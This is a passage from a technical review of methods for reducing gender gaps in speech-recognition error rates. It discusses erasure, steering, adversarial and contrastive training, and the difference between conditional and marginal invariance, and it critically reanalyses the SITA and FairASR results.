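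The separation has limits. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used LEACE to remove the identity of 40 speakers from HuBERT's embeddings, and found that a probe could still tell 40 other speakers apart. Fitting the erasure to 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Removing more directions worked better, and removing up to 500 did little harm to information about speech sounds, but removing speaker identity completely did damage that information. Gender should be easier to remove than identity because it has two classes. But an erasure that looks perfect for the speakers used to fit it may still fail for new ones, so a gender probe also has to be tested on new speakers.

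### Steering men's embeddings towards women's

Bourrel and colleagues tried steering, which shifts embeddings instead of deleting part of them and requires no retraining. If a recogniser makes more errors on men's speech and its encoder represents men differently from women, shifting men's embeddings towards women's might make men's speech easier to recognise.

They computed the direction to move in, *v*, in two ways. One was the average embedding of the group with fewer errors minus that of the group with more. The other used the weights of a probe that separates the two groups. While the recogniser processed a recording from the worse-served group, they added the direction, at a chosen strength *α*, to every embedding *h* at one layer:

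*h* → *h* + *α* *v* / ‖*v*‖.

After many exploratory runs with different models, layers, steering strengths and pairs of groups, the researchers chose 22 settings, most because they looked promising and some as controls, and ran each again with and without steering. The WER of the steered group fell in 18 of the 22, and in nine of those the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely below zero. The largest reduction was 0.69 percentage points, from 11.96% to 11.27%, for native Spanish speakers steered towards native English speakers, and was measured on 36 recordings.

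Two of the reruns on gender show that the embeddings and the errors are only loosely connected. In both, the researchers steered 779 recordings of men and counted how many a probe at the next layer then classified as women's.

| | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as women's at the next layer, before and after steering | 5.52% → 99.87% | 8.09% → 99.87% |
| Classified as women's at the last layer, without and with steering | 5.13% → 96.53% | 39.67% → 40.56% |
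| Men's WER, before and after | 12.81% → 12.57% | 36.76% → 36.88% |

Bourrel and colleagues call the wav2vec 2.0 result the clearest failure, since the probe's classification changed for nearly every man and recognition got slightly worse. The 0.12-point increase in error is well within chance, so "no detectable effect" is a safer description than "worse". The shift had also disappeared by the last layer, so the output layer never received embeddings that the probe would have classified as women's, which makes the result weaker evidence than it seems.

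The Whisper result is more informative, because the shift lasted to the end of the encoder. Steering only the men's recordings lowered their WER by 0.24 points, which closed almost a third of the original 0.76-point gap between men and women. That isn't enough to call it a success, because if WERs vary between recordings with a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap of 0.76 points in a sample this size is smaller than its standard error. The researchers had also picked the setting because it had looked promising, which tends to make an effect seem larger than it is.

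For gender in Whisper, probe accuracy didn't help find the best layer for steering either. The probe worked best at layer 9, but steering with the difference between averages worked best at layer 23. Across layers, probe accuracy and the benefit of steering were uncorrelated (0.004). For age in HuBERT, they were clearly correlated (0.64), so probes may be a useful guide in some cases, but not in general.

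The design has several weaknesses, most of which Bourrel and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't try random directions of the same size, so the small gains may be unrelated to gender. They chose settings and measured results without a held-out test set. They also averaged embeddings over the whole 30-second input, including the silence added to fill it. A six-second clip would contribute 300 embeddings of speech and 1,200 of padding, so padding may have shaped the directions more than speech did.

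Using a single fixed direction is also crude, because the method adds the same numbers everywhere, while the difference between women's and men's formants varies by vowel and nearly disappears in silence. These results therefore count against a simple shift as a remedy, but a retrained encoder, which can adjust each sound separately, might still do better. No one could deploy the method as tested, because it requires knowing each speaker's gender before transcribing.

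### Following the gap through the layers

Another way to look for the cause is to find where in the encoder the gap first appears. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron and colleagues trained a separate recogniser on each layer of seven pretrained encoders and the encoder of Whisper medium. Each recogniser was a single linear layer that turned embeddings into text. A recogniser this simple makes many errors, but it has little capacity to develop biases of its own, so differences between groups should mostly come from the embeddings. They tested the recognisers on Fair-Speech and the Sonos corpus, with five repetitions.

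On the Sonos recordings, the gaps by age, dialect and native language were smallest in the earliest layers, where recognition was worst for everyone, and grew as overall WER fell. Later layers evidently improved recognition more for adults and native speakers than for others. The pattern was similar in an encoder pretrained only on French, so a shortage of some groups in English training data can't fully explain it.

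The gender gap hardly changed from layer to layer. In fine-tuned encoders tested on the same corpus, gender becomes harder to read from the later layers. If readable gender caused the gap, the gap should shrink there too, so this is some evidence against the idea that stored gender causes errors.

But a flat line has more than one explanation. Women and men have almost the same error rates on these clean recordings, so there was hardly any gap to measure. Fair-Speech is a better test because its raw gap, against men, is large. On that dataset, gaps by ethnicity grew as recognition improved in every encoder, but Herron and colleagues report no such relationship for gender. A gap that stays constant through all the layers could come from the recordings or from processing before the first layer tested. They also measured gaps in percentage points, and a gap that is constant in percentage points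 grows relative to overall WER as WER falls.

The same study tested a training method meant to make recognition fairer. The method adds two classifiers during fine-tuning, one that rewards the encoder for keeping the speaker's identity in a middle layer and one that penalises it for keeping that identity in a late layer. Fine-tuning improved recognition overall but had a negligible effect on the gaps, with or without the classifiers. This is weak evidence about gender, because there was almost no gender gap to close.

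Age is a better test of the idea because children had clearly more errors than adults. In their study of speaker groups, Herron and colleagues found that a late adversarial classifier of this kind makes age, like gender, harder to read than ordinary fine-tuning does, but the gap between children and adults remained. Making a trait harder to read was therefore not enough to reduce the errors associated with it, at least with a method that targets the speaker's identity and may leave part of the trait behind.

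The phoneme analysis suggests why. Herron and colleagues found that adding the two classifiers did not change how widely each group's phonemes scatter or how much a phoneme classifier gains from training on a single group. Adversarial training is meant to remove consistent differences between groups, but ordinary fine-tuning had already left few of these in the later layers. The remaining variation was mostly scatter, which is greater in children's speech. Herron and colleagues suggest contrastive training as a possible remedy because it can draw embeddings of the same phoneme together.

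## What gender invariance means and what it can guarantee

An encoder is gender-invariant if its embeddings do not vary with the speaker's gender. This can mean two things, only one of which guarantees anything about errors. Let *Z* be the embeddings of a recording, *A* the speaker's gender and *Y* the words spoken.

- Marginal invariance means that *Z* is independent of *A*. Over all speech pooled, every embedding is as common among women's recordings as among men's. With equal numbers of each, a gender classifier that sees only the embeddings can do no better than guess.
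- Conditional invariance means that *Z* is independent of *A* given *Y*. For each text, every embedding is as common when women say it as when men do. A gender classifier then gains nothing from the embeddings, even if it also knows what the speaker said.

In both definitions, *Z* is the whole sequence of embeddings that the decoder receives, not an average over the recording.

### Why conditional invariance equalises errors

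The proof takes four steps.

1. Under conditional invariance, the embeddings of a text *y* have the same distribution for women and men: P(*Z* = *z* | *Y* = *y*, woman) = P(*Z* = *z* | *Y* = *y*, man).
2. The same decoder serves everyone and sees only the embeddings. The transcripts it produces for *y* therefore also have the same distribution for women and men.
3. The number of word errors depends only on the transcript and on *y*, so women and men have the same average number of errors on *y*.
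4. If both groups say the same texts equally often, their total errors and total words are in the same proportion, and their WERs are equal.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proves the equivalent result for any binary classifier applied to the embeddings. The proof above likewise holds for any decoder, including one that contains a language model.

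Real encoders are never exactly invariant, but a similar argument applies to approximate invariance. If every event's probability differs by at most 3 percentage points between the two distributions in step 1, the chance of a wrong transcript for that text also differs by at most 3 points.

The last step fails if women and men say different things. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 4% on simple commands and 12% on song titles for both women and men. If song titles make up a quarter of women's words and half of men's, the WER is 6% for women and 8% for men, even with perfect conditional invariance.

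The proof also doesn't limit the number of errors. An encoder that produced the same numbers for every recording would be perfectly invariant, but its output couldn't be used to transcribe anyone's speech.

### Why hiding gender is not enough

Marginal invariance gives no such guarantee. For example, a recogniser might only have to tell "yes" from "no". Women and men say each word half the time, and the encoder has only two possible embeddings, one for each word. It produces the wrong one for 5% of women's recordings and 20% of men's.

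| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" recordings that get the "yes" embedding | 95% | 80% |
| "No" recordings that get the "yes" embedding | 5% | 20% |
| All recordings that get the "yes" embedding | 50% | 50% |
| Recordings transcribed wrongly | 5% | 20% |

Half of the men's recordings and half of the women's get each embedding, so a classifier given only the embedding can't predict gender better than chance. Yet men have four times as many errors. A classifier given the spoken word too could do better. When the embedding doesn't match the word, the speaker is a man 80% of the time, so guessing "man" for mismatches and "woman" for matches is right 57.5% of the time. The embeddings are therefore marginally invariant but not conditionally invariant.

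The gap could be even larger. If the encoder swapped the embeddings for "yes" and "no" only when the speaker was a man, gender still could not be inferred from the embeddings, but a decoder that worked perfectly for women would get every man's word wrong.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a general limit that covers both cases. The gap in error rates is at most the sum of three terms:

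- the errors that would remain in each group with the best possible decoder for that group, added together;
- the distance between the two groups' distributions of embeddings;
- how often the best decoder for women and the best decoder for men disagree.

Marginal invariance makes only the distance between the distributions zero. In the table, the remaining errors add up to 25 points, which allows the 15-point gap. The swapped embeddings have no such errors, but the best decoders always disagree, so the gap can reach 100 points.

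Marginal invariance can also create errors when the groups say different things. Suppose women say "yes" 70% of the time and men 50%. If the embeddings are marginally invariant, the recogniser has to write "yes" equally often for both. If it does so 60% of the time, at least 10% of each group's transcripts are wrong. Whatever that share is, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference between 70% and 50%.

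Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census data by training a model to hide people's gender while predicting whether they earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31% of men and 11% of women earned that much. At the strongest setting, the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much fell from 18.9 to 2.8 points, and the overall error rate rose from 15.7% to 20.1%. The gap between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 to 11.2 points. It was still 10.6 points at the best settings, though Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing.

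Conditional invariance avoids this problem because it lets the embeddings differ between women and men where their words differ. As a result, a gender probe can score above chance on a conditionally invariant encoder. If the embeddings represented "yes" and "no" perfectly and women said "yes" more often, as above, guessing "woman" for every "yes" would be right 60% of the time. Whether a probe scores at chance or above it therefore doesn't prove whether an invariance method has worked.

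### When the recordings lack the information

Whether conditional invariance reduces accuracy depends on why men's error rate is 20% in the example. If their recordings contain the information needed to recognize the words but the encoder fails to use it, a better encoder could lower men's error rate to 5%, the same as women's.

If the information is missing from men's recordings, no encoder can get men's error rate below 20%. Conditional invariance is then possible only if women's error rate rises to 20%. The encoder could achieve this by swapping the embeddings of one in six of women's recordings, chosen at random, which would lower accuracy for women without improving it for men.

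An invariance loss alone is equally low whether men's embeddings improve or women's get worse. The recognition loss is lower if men's improve. In practice, engineers add the two losses, so the result depends on the weight they give each one and on what the recordings contain.

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) describes a different obstacle. If the target and the protected trait are statistically related, a representation may be unable to keep everything about the target and nothing about the trait. When women and men say the same texts, words and gender are unrelated, so this obstacle disappears. But the paper's main analysis of classification assumes that the input always determines the right answer, which is not true when noise drowns out a word in a recording.

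### Gradient reversal

One family of training methods adds a gender classifier and trains the encoder to make it fail. Lin and colleagues describe this as a minimax problem, in which the encoder has to serve the main task while leaving the classifier as little information as possible. For a recogniser, gradient reversal works like this:

1. The encoder turns a recording into embeddings.
2. The decoder turns the embeddings into text, and the gender classifier uses the same embeddings to guess the speaker's gender. Each has its own loss, *L*<sub>text</sub> and *L*<sub>gender</sub>, which is high when its answers are wrong.
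3. The training program adjusts the decoder to lower *L*<sub>text</sub> and the classifier to lower *L*<sub>gender</sub>.
4. It adjusts the encoder to lower *L*<sub>text</sub> − *λ* *L*<sub>gender</sub>, which rewards the encoder for making the classifier's loss higher. The number *λ* sets how much this counts.
5. The classifier adapts to the new embeddings, and the cycle repeats.

The name comes from a layer between the encoder and the classifier. The layer passes the embeddings to the classifier unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the gradient of the classifier's loss by −*λ* before passing it to the encoder.

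Suppose raising one encoder weight slightly would lower the recognition loss by 1 unit and the classifier's loss by 2, because the weight helps with both tasks. With *λ* = 0.1, the encoder's combined loss would fall by 0.8, so training raises the weight. With *λ* = 1, the combined loss would rise by 1, so training lowers the weight, which makes recognition worse.

Engineers can keep *λ* fixed or increase it during training. Gaido, Fucci and colleagues, in *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*, give the formula

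*λ* = 2 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*γp*</sup>) − 1,

where *p* is the share of training completed and *γ* sets the speed. With *γ* = 10, *λ* starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and is 0.99 by the halfway point. Gradient reversal can be unstable. When Gaido and colleagues trained a speech translation system from scratch, the training diverged unless *λ* stayed at a small fixed value.

Embeddings can still encode gender even when the classifier used in training ends at chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used gradient reversal to hide tweet writers' race, gender or age. In one experiment on race, the classifier used in training was 49.0% accurate, no better than guessing. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished embeddings, reached 56.0%. For gender, a new classifier reached 58.5%. Larger classifiers,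 several classifiers at once and higher values of *λ* all helped, but none removed the information completely.

A likely reason is that the classifier used in training learns from embeddings that keep changing, while the new classifier learns from fixed ones. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar partial removal and adds that complete removal is especially unlikely when the classifier is too simple or the trait is correlated with what the model has to predict.

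Even a perfect result would only be marginal invariance, because the classifier receives the embeddings but not the words. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao and colleagues aim for conditional invariance by using a separate classifier for each correct answer. That is manageable with two answers but not with a vocabulary of thousands of words. Giving one classifier the correct word as an extra input is more practical, and *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) notes that this lets such methods handle more than two answers.

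### InfoNCE with pairs across gender

Contrastive training can aim at conditional invariance more directly, because it compares recordings of the same words. Xu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *SITA*, use it for Hmong, a language in which the pitch pattern of a syllable can change a word's meaning. Their loss for speaker gender works as follows:

1. Take a recording of a word, called the anchor, such as a woman saying "train".
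2. Choose as the positive a recording of the same word in the voice of a speaker of the other gender. Voice conversion can supply one if no real recording exists.
3. Choose recordings of other words as negatives.
4. Scale all the embeddings to length 1 and calculate the anchor's similarity to each of the others. To do this, multiply the two embeddings number by number and add up the products. The result is 1 for identical embeddings and 0 for embeddings at right angles.
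5. Calculate the loss and adjust the encoder to lower it.

The loss is InfoNCE. With *s*<sup>+</sup> for the similarity to the positive, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*N*</sub> for the similarities to the negatives and *τ* for a setting called the temperature,

loss = −ln [ *e*<sup>*s*⁺/*τ*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*s*⁺/*τ*</sup> + *e*<sup>*s*₁/*τ*</sup> + … + *e*<sup>*s*ₙ/*τ*</sup>) ].

The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of all the candidates, so the loss is low when the anchor is much more similar to the positive than to any negative. A low temperature exaggerates differences in similarity.

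If the temperature is 0.1, the positive similarity is 0.6 and the three negatives have similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the four terms are *e*<sup>6</sup> ≈ 403.4, *e*<sup>3</sup> ≈ 20.1, *e*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7.4 and *e*<sup>1</sup> ≈ 2.7. The fraction is 403.4 / 433.6 ≈ 0.93, and the loss is about 0.07. At a similarity of 0.6, the woman's and the man's embeddings are still 53 degrees apart, but making them identical would lower the loss by only about 0.07, to about 0.001.

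Gender can remain perfectly readable at this point. Suppose each embedding has a part that represents the word and one extra number that is 0.45 for women and −0.45 for men. When a woman and a man say the same word, the word part adds 0.8 to the similarity and the gender number subtracts about 0.2, giving about 0.6. A probe using only the extra number would identify every speaker's gender correctly.

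The choice of negatives affects how strongly the loss discourages encoding gender. If the negatives have the anchor's gender, the gender number makes them more similar to the anchor and the positive less similar, so removing it lowers the loss. If all the negatives have the other gender, as the positive does, the number lowers every similarity by the same 0.2, which cancels out of the fraction. Removing the number then helps only by freeing room the encoder could use to tell words apart.

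Three negatives are also very few. With 100 negatives at each of the three similarities, the loss would be about 2.1, so training would change the embeddings much more strongly. But a low loss still doesn't show that the pair is close, because the encoder can also lower the loss by moving other words away from the anchor.

### Keeping voice and words apart

A third approach keeps gender in the embeddings but stores it separately from the words. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) measure the overlap, Λ, between the directions that distinguish voices and those that distinguish texts. Λ is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that for a linear probe reading only the text directions, the average squared difference between two groups' mean outputs is *δ*²Λ/*m*, where *δ* is the distance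 between the groups' average embeddings and *m* is the number of directions in each set. If there is no overlap, the voice doesn't shift the probe's output.

Across ten encoders, the measured difference closely followed the overlap (a correlation of 0.93). A single text-to-speech system generated the recordings, reading 120 texts in 24 voices and ten styles. Both quantities come from the same embeddings, so the result supports the geometric argument but doesn't show that overlap causes word errors.

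Equal average outputs also don't guarantee equal error rates. If a probe's output is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the average in the two-word example is zero for both women and men, but the 15-point gap remains.

### From an invariance loss to a smaller gap

To argue that training with an invariance loss will shrink the gender gap at no cost, one has to assume all of the following:

1. **The loss produces invariance.** Both gradient reversal and InfoNCE can look successful while gender is still readable.
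2. **The invariance is conditional.** Kim, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FairASR*, combine gradient reversal with InfoNCE, but each positive is an altered copy of the same recording. The speaker is therefore the same, and nothing in the method compares a woman and a man saying the same words.
3. **The loss acts on what the decoder reads.** Han, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Accented Speech Recognition*, apply their contrastive loss to 16 numbers calculated from each 512-number embedding by a linear formula. At least 496 independent directions in the embedding have no effect on those 16 numbers, so differences between speakers could remain there. Averaging over time leaves a similar loophole, since the sequences 1, −1 and 0, 0 have the same average.
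4. **Later training doesn't undo it.** Kim and colleagues fine-tune their recogniser with an ordinary CTC loss and expect the invariance to last, but nothing in that loss preserves it. Xu and colleagues freeze the layers they have trained for invariance and fine-tune only the layers above them.
5. **It holds for new speakers and recordings.** *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no fixed representation can guarantee equal rates of each answer across groups for every possible population. Invariance learned from audiobooks may therefore fail on phone calls.
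6. **The same decoder serves everyone and has no other source of information about gender.** Ordinary recognisers meet this condition.
7. **Women and men say equally easy things.** Otherwise a gap remains even with perfect conditional invariance.
8. **The recordings contain the missing words.** Otherwise equality requires levelling down.
9. **Recognition doesn't need what the loss removes.** In Hmong, pitch reflects both the speaker and the word, so an encoder that discarded it to hide gender would confuse words. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second loss that pushes apart words differing only in tone.

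All but the sixth can easily fail. Researchers can test several of them directly, for example by training a new probe on the final embeddings of new speakers, with the spoken words as an extra input. It is harder to establish whether information is missing from the recordings.

### Hidden traits and equal errors in text classifiers

More evidence on this question comes from text than from speech. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared eight training methods on two tasks, classifying tweets as happy or sad and identifying a person's profession from a short biography. The protected trait was the author's dialect, as a stand-in for ethnicity, in the tweets and the person's gender in the biographies. The table gives the gap in correct answers between groups, combined over all classes, and the accuracy of a new classifier trained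 to predict the protected trait from the embeddings.

| Method | Tweets, gap | Tweets, trait read correctly | Biographies, gap | Biographies, trait read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 points | 87.9% | 14.9 points | 98.0% |
| Adversarial training | 9.6 points | 78.8% | 9.4 points | 88.6% |
| Contrastive loss for marginal invariance | 11.9 points | 54.2% | 15.7 points | 76.3% |
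| Model uses the trait, with balanced training | 9.9 points | 100% | 9.6 points | 100% |

The contrastive loss hid the trait best, but on biographies it left a slightly larger gap than ordinary training. The method that explicitly used the trait had one of the smallest gaps on both tasks. Across all methods, how well a method hid the trait was almost uncorrelated with how small its gap was (0.07 for tweets and −0.22 for biographies).

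With only eight methods, these correlations can't rule out a moderate link. They also don't contradict the proof about conditional invariance. Shen and colleagues tried a contrastive loss aimed at conditional invariance, but a new classifier could still identify the trait at least 80% of the time, so the method probably fell far short of conditional invariance. The results do show that a model can have a small gap without hiding the trait, and that hiding the trait better than other methods doesn't ensure a smaller gap.

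### Uses that depend on the speaker's voice

Removing gender information from an encoder can also harm other uses of it, such as translation into French, where the choice between "né" and "née" can depend on the speaker's voice. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci et al., 2025) found that formants matter more than pitch when translation systems choose such forms, and that one system often relied on how the speaker said "I".

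The researchers don't recommend relying on the voice, because it is not a reliable guide to someone's gender and using it this way could harm people whose voices don't match expectations. Gaido and colleagues raise the same objection, include transgender speakers among those at risk, and propose telling the system the speaker's gender explicitly. Their best version chose the right form for 84.0% of words about women speakers. Adding gradient reversal, which was meant to make the system use the label instead of the voice, lowered this to 70.9% because the system defaulted to masculine forms more often.

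## Tests of contrastive training across gender

A direct test would be to train an encoder to produce similar representations of the same words spoken by women and men, then compare each group's WER before and after. The two best-known attempts each do only part of this. Xu and colleagues train on cross-gender pairs but don't report WER by gender, while Kim and colleagues report it but use a method that never compares a woman and a man saying the same thing.

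### Same word, other gender

Xu and colleagues chose Hmong, which has seven tones and few recordings. In its usual spelling the last letter marks the tone, so "liab" (red) and "liam" (to blame) differ only in pitch and voice quality. A high tone in a man's voice can have the same pitch as a low tone in a woman's.

Eight native speakers, three women and five men, read lists of single words with a three-second pause after each. This gave 8,570 recordings of 163 base words in various tones. The training, called SITA, has two stages:

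1. The starting point is XLS-R, a 24-layer relative of wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on 128 languages. Xu and colleagues train its middle layers, from the 13th up to the 19th or 21st, with two losses of equal weight. One is InfoNCE, with the same word and tone in the voice of a speaker of the other gender as the positive and 20 other words as negatives. The other pushes apart recordings of one base word in different tones, and includes a small classifier that learns to name the tone.
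2. They freeze the layers up to that point and train the remaining ones to transcribe, using CTC. In some versions the recogniser also learns to imitate the outputs of an XLS-R fine-tuned in the ordinary way, a technique called knowledge distillation.

The main measure is cross-gender word retrieval. A program takes a woman's recording and ranks all the men's recordings by how similar their embeddings are to hers. Retrieval succeeds if the top-ranked recording is of the same word in the same tone. The program then does the reverse, ranking the women's recordings by how similar their embeddings are to a man's.

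The unchanged XLS-R had a success rate of 0.07 for women's queries and 0.10 for men's. After SITA training, the rates were 0.63 and 0.59. A version that used the same labels but replaced the cross-gender loss with gradient reversal reached 0.37 and 0.24. The table averages the two rates for each model and adds the WER where the paper gives one. In this test, a transcript counts as correct only if the tone is also right.

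| Training | Average retrieval | WER |
|---|---|---|
| XLS-R, unchanged | 0.09 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning for recognition | 0.39 | 46.1% |
| Gradient reversal on gender | 0.31 | |
| UniSpeech, an earlier method that mixes contrastive and transcription losses | 0.61 | |
| SITA, layer 21 | 0.61 | 55.0% |
| SITA, layer 19, with distillation | 0.55 | 51.1% |
| SITA, layer 24, top 12 layers retrained in stage 2 | 0.37 | 47.7% |
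| All losses in a single stage, layer 24 | 0.71 | 78.2% |

SITA's best retrieval and its best WER come from different versions. One version retrieves 61% of words across gender, but its WER is nearly nine points above that of ordinary fine-tuning. Another has a WER of 51.1% but retrieves 55% of words. Training with all the losses at once gave the best retrieval in the table, but a WER above 75%.

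Freezing layers, rather than invariance itself, could explain much of the loss of accuracy. Without distillation, the WER was 47.7% when stage 2 could update 12 layers, 53.4% with five, 55.0% with three and 56.7% with only the output layer. One would expect more errors when fewer layers learn to transcribe, whatever the frozen layers contain.

CTC training undid most of the alignment when it could change the encoder. Retrieval at layer 24 was 0.57 with the encoder frozen after stage 1, but fell to 0.37 when recognition training could change the same layers. That is slightly below what ordinary fine-tuning achieves without any cross-gender loss.

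All of these numbers come from small samples. Almost every retrieval score in the main comparison is a multiple of 1/70 for women's queries and 1/280 for men's, so the test probably used 70 queries from women and 280 from men. A score of 0.63 from 70 queries has a margin of error of about 0.11, and the true uncertainty is larger because only three women took part. SITA and UniSpeech are therefore tied on retrieval, though SITA separates tones better. Most of the WERs are multiples of 1/436. If the test had 436 words, the five-point gap between SITA and ordinary fine-tuning is 22 words, which could be chance.

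Xu and colleagues also had SITA and Whisper transcribe the seven tones of the base word "lia". SITA's recogniser got the base word right every time and the tone right in three cases. Whisper's output included "Leah", "LEARN!" and "moves".

### Why retrieval doesn't measure the error gap

The SITA paper gives no separate WERs for women and men in its main text or appendices. It gives one retrieval score for each gender's queries, but these scores can't substitute for separate WERs because each depends on the embeddings of both groups.

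Suppose an encoder represents every word correctly when women say it, but scrambles 30% of words when men say them. The test set has one recording of each word per gender, and each query must retrieve the same word spoken by the other gender. Every pair includes a man's recording, and retrieval fails whenever that recording is scrambled, so women's and men's queries both succeed 70% of the time. Yet a recogniser using these embeddings would get 30% of the men's words wrong and none of the women's.

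Conversely, retrieval can fail even when transcription works. If an encoder stored the word in some of its output numbers and the speaker's gender in others, and the gender numbers were large, a woman's "train" might sit closer to a man's "plane" than to his "train". Retrieval would then fail badly, but a decoder that had learned to ignore the gender numbers would still transcribe everyone correctly.

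More generally, retrieval compares recordings with each other, while a recogniser passes each recording separately through the remaining layers, which can correct differences between speakers or introduce new errors. In SITA's results, ordinary fine-tuning has much worse retrieval than any of the two-stage versions that keep their middle layers frozen, but a lower WER than all of them.

Retrieval also doesn't establish how invariant the embeddings are, since a match only has to be closer than the other candidates. Xu and colleagues joined single words into four-word sequences and changed one word at a time. Changing the word's speaker moved the embedding of the whole sequence about three-quarters as far as changing the word's tone did (0.102 compared with 0.135). This is better than the other encoders they tested, where the two changes had about equal effects, but the speaker's voice still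 affected the embedding considerably. They don't report a gender probe.

Reporting WER by gender would have been easy, since the speakers' genders are known, but a comparison of three women and five men could reliably detect only a large gap. Even if WER varied between speakers with a standard deviation of only 5 points, the gap would have to be about 10 points or more.

### Converted voices and new voices

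Xu and colleagues created some of SITA's positives artificially, using the voice-conversion program FreeVC to produce 3,600 extra copies of training words in the voices of other training speakers. When they retrained the layer-21 version without these copies, the success rate fell from 0.63 to 0.61 for women's queries and rose from 0.59 to 0.80 for men's. They conclude that voice conversion is optional and suggest that its artefacts may do harm in some cases.

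The large gain for men's queries is doubtful. The scores without conversion are impossible with 280 queries but exactly match a set of 343, so the versions with and without conversion were probably tested on different sets. That leaves the result for women's queries, where the two versions differ by one recording out of 70. This suggests that conversion adds little when a corpus already has women and men reading the same words. Few corpora have such recordings; in LibriSpeech, for example, the readers mostly read different books, so making cross-gender pairs would require conversion or a search for shared words.

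Xu and colleagues split the main test by word, not by speaker, so the training data probably included most of the test voices. For a separate test, they held out one man entirely and searched for his words among the women's recordings. The layer-19 version succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary fine-tuning and 41% for gradient reversal. The layer-21 version, which had done best on familiar voices, succeeded 57% of the time.

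Tests of another loss show that results with known speakers can be misleading. This loss penalises a pair of different words only if their similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. With known speakers, it raised the success rate of women's queries from 0.63 to 0.82 at layer 21, but with the new man it scored 0.30, about half InfoNCE's score.

Cross-gender training doesn't always make recognition worse. Xu and colleagues applied SITA to single Mandarin syllables read by six people and tested it on a man whose speech was not used to train the encoder. The best version without distillation had a WER of 2.7%, compared with 3.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, or about 14 fewer errors in 1,640 syllables. Because he was the only test speaker, the test could not measure a gap between men and women.

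### FairASR, and a gap that shrank on paper

Kim and colleagues published WERs for both genders. Their method, FairASR, takes a recogniser already trained on LibriSpeech and trains it further on Fair-Speech with two losses. The first is InfoNCE, which uses an altered copy of the same recording as the positive. The second is a contrastive loss over demographic labels, with its gradient reversed. Without the reversal, this loss would draw together all recordings from the same group. Reversing the gradient pushes them apart, so that groups which form separate clusters become mixed. They then fine-tune the encoder for recognition with CTC.

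The baseline uses the same procedure with only the first loss. The table also includes the paper's figures for Whisper large-v2. The relative gap is the difference between women's and men's WER, divided by men's WER.

| | InfoNCE alone | FairASR | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's WER | 5.31% | 5.68% | 3.86% |
| Men's WER | 8.00% | 8.47% | 7.91% |
| Absolute gap | 2.69 points | 2.79 points | 4.05 points |
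| Relative gap | 33.6% | 32.9% | 51.2% |

FairASR made recognition worse for both groups, raising WER by 7% for women and 6% for men. This difference narrowed the relative gap slightly, but the absolute gap widened by 0.1 points. Kim and colleagues call the reductions in the gaps significant but report no statistical test. FairASR fails the standard that a remedy should lower the worse-served group's errors without raising the other group's.

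The gender results fit a wider pattern. Of the 18 groups tested, by age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language, 16 had a higher WER with FairASR than without it. The relative gap between ethnic groups fell from 53.3% to 48.9%, but the WER of Black speakers, the group with the highest WER, rose from 8.87% to 9.52%. The gap shrank because the WER of Hispanic speakers, the group with the lowest WER, rose proportionally more.

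Whisper has by far the widest gender gap of the three models, which Kim and colleagues treat as a significant shortcoming. Yet Whisper transcribes men's speech slightly more accurately than FairASR does, and women's speech much more accurately.

Even the small relative improvement depends on the settings. Kim and colleagues tried three weights for the demographic loss. The relative gender gap was 35.2% at a weight of 0.01, 32.9% at 0.1 and 33.9% at 1, so a heavier weight did not reliably narrow it. A variant that calculates the two losses from separate sets of numbers, tested at one of those weights, gave a gap of 34.9%. Only the 32.9% gap, which is the one in their main results, is below the baseline of 33.6%. The absolute gap was wider than the baseline in all four tests. With a single figure for each setting, differences this small may be due to chance.

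The test speakers were probably also in the training data. Kim and colleagues divided the recordings so that each group's share was the same in the training and test sets, but they don't mention keeping speakers apart. Fair-Speech doesn't identify its speakers, so to separate them they would first have had to estimate who was speaking, as Herron and colleagues did. Fair-Speech has about 43 usable recordings per person, and Kim and colleagues set aside a tenth for testing. With a random split, a typical speaker would have about four recordings in the test set and the rest in training.

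The overlap makes the comparison with Whisper worse for FairASR, since Whisper wasn't trained on these voices. The results also provide little evidence of how well the recogniser would work on voices outside its training data. But both versions of the Kim recogniser had the same advantage, so the overlap doesn't explain why adding the demographic loss raised the WER.

The method might have had little effect on the gap for at least two reasons. First, the embeddings may still have contained gender information. Kim and colleagues' evidence that they didn't is a two-dimensional plot in which the groups look more mixed, but a classifier trained on all the dimensions might still have separated them. The later CTC training could also have restored what the first stage removed, as it did in SITA when the layers weren't frozen. Second, gender itself may have caused little of the gap. Herron and colleagues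 found no significant gender gap on this corpus among speakers matched on other traits, so a method that hides gender would have little to correct.

### Drawing each group together instead

Koudounas, Giobergia and colleagues (2024), in *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Mitigate Bias in Speech Models*, introduced CLUES, which, in contrast to FairASR, trains the encoder to place recordings from the same subgroup close together and those from different subgroups apart. The idea is that a model can perform better on a subgroup if it represents that subgroup's distinctive features.

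CLUES adds three contrastive losses to ordinary training:

- A task loss draws together recordings with the same correct answer.
- A subgroup loss draws together recordings from the same subgroup.
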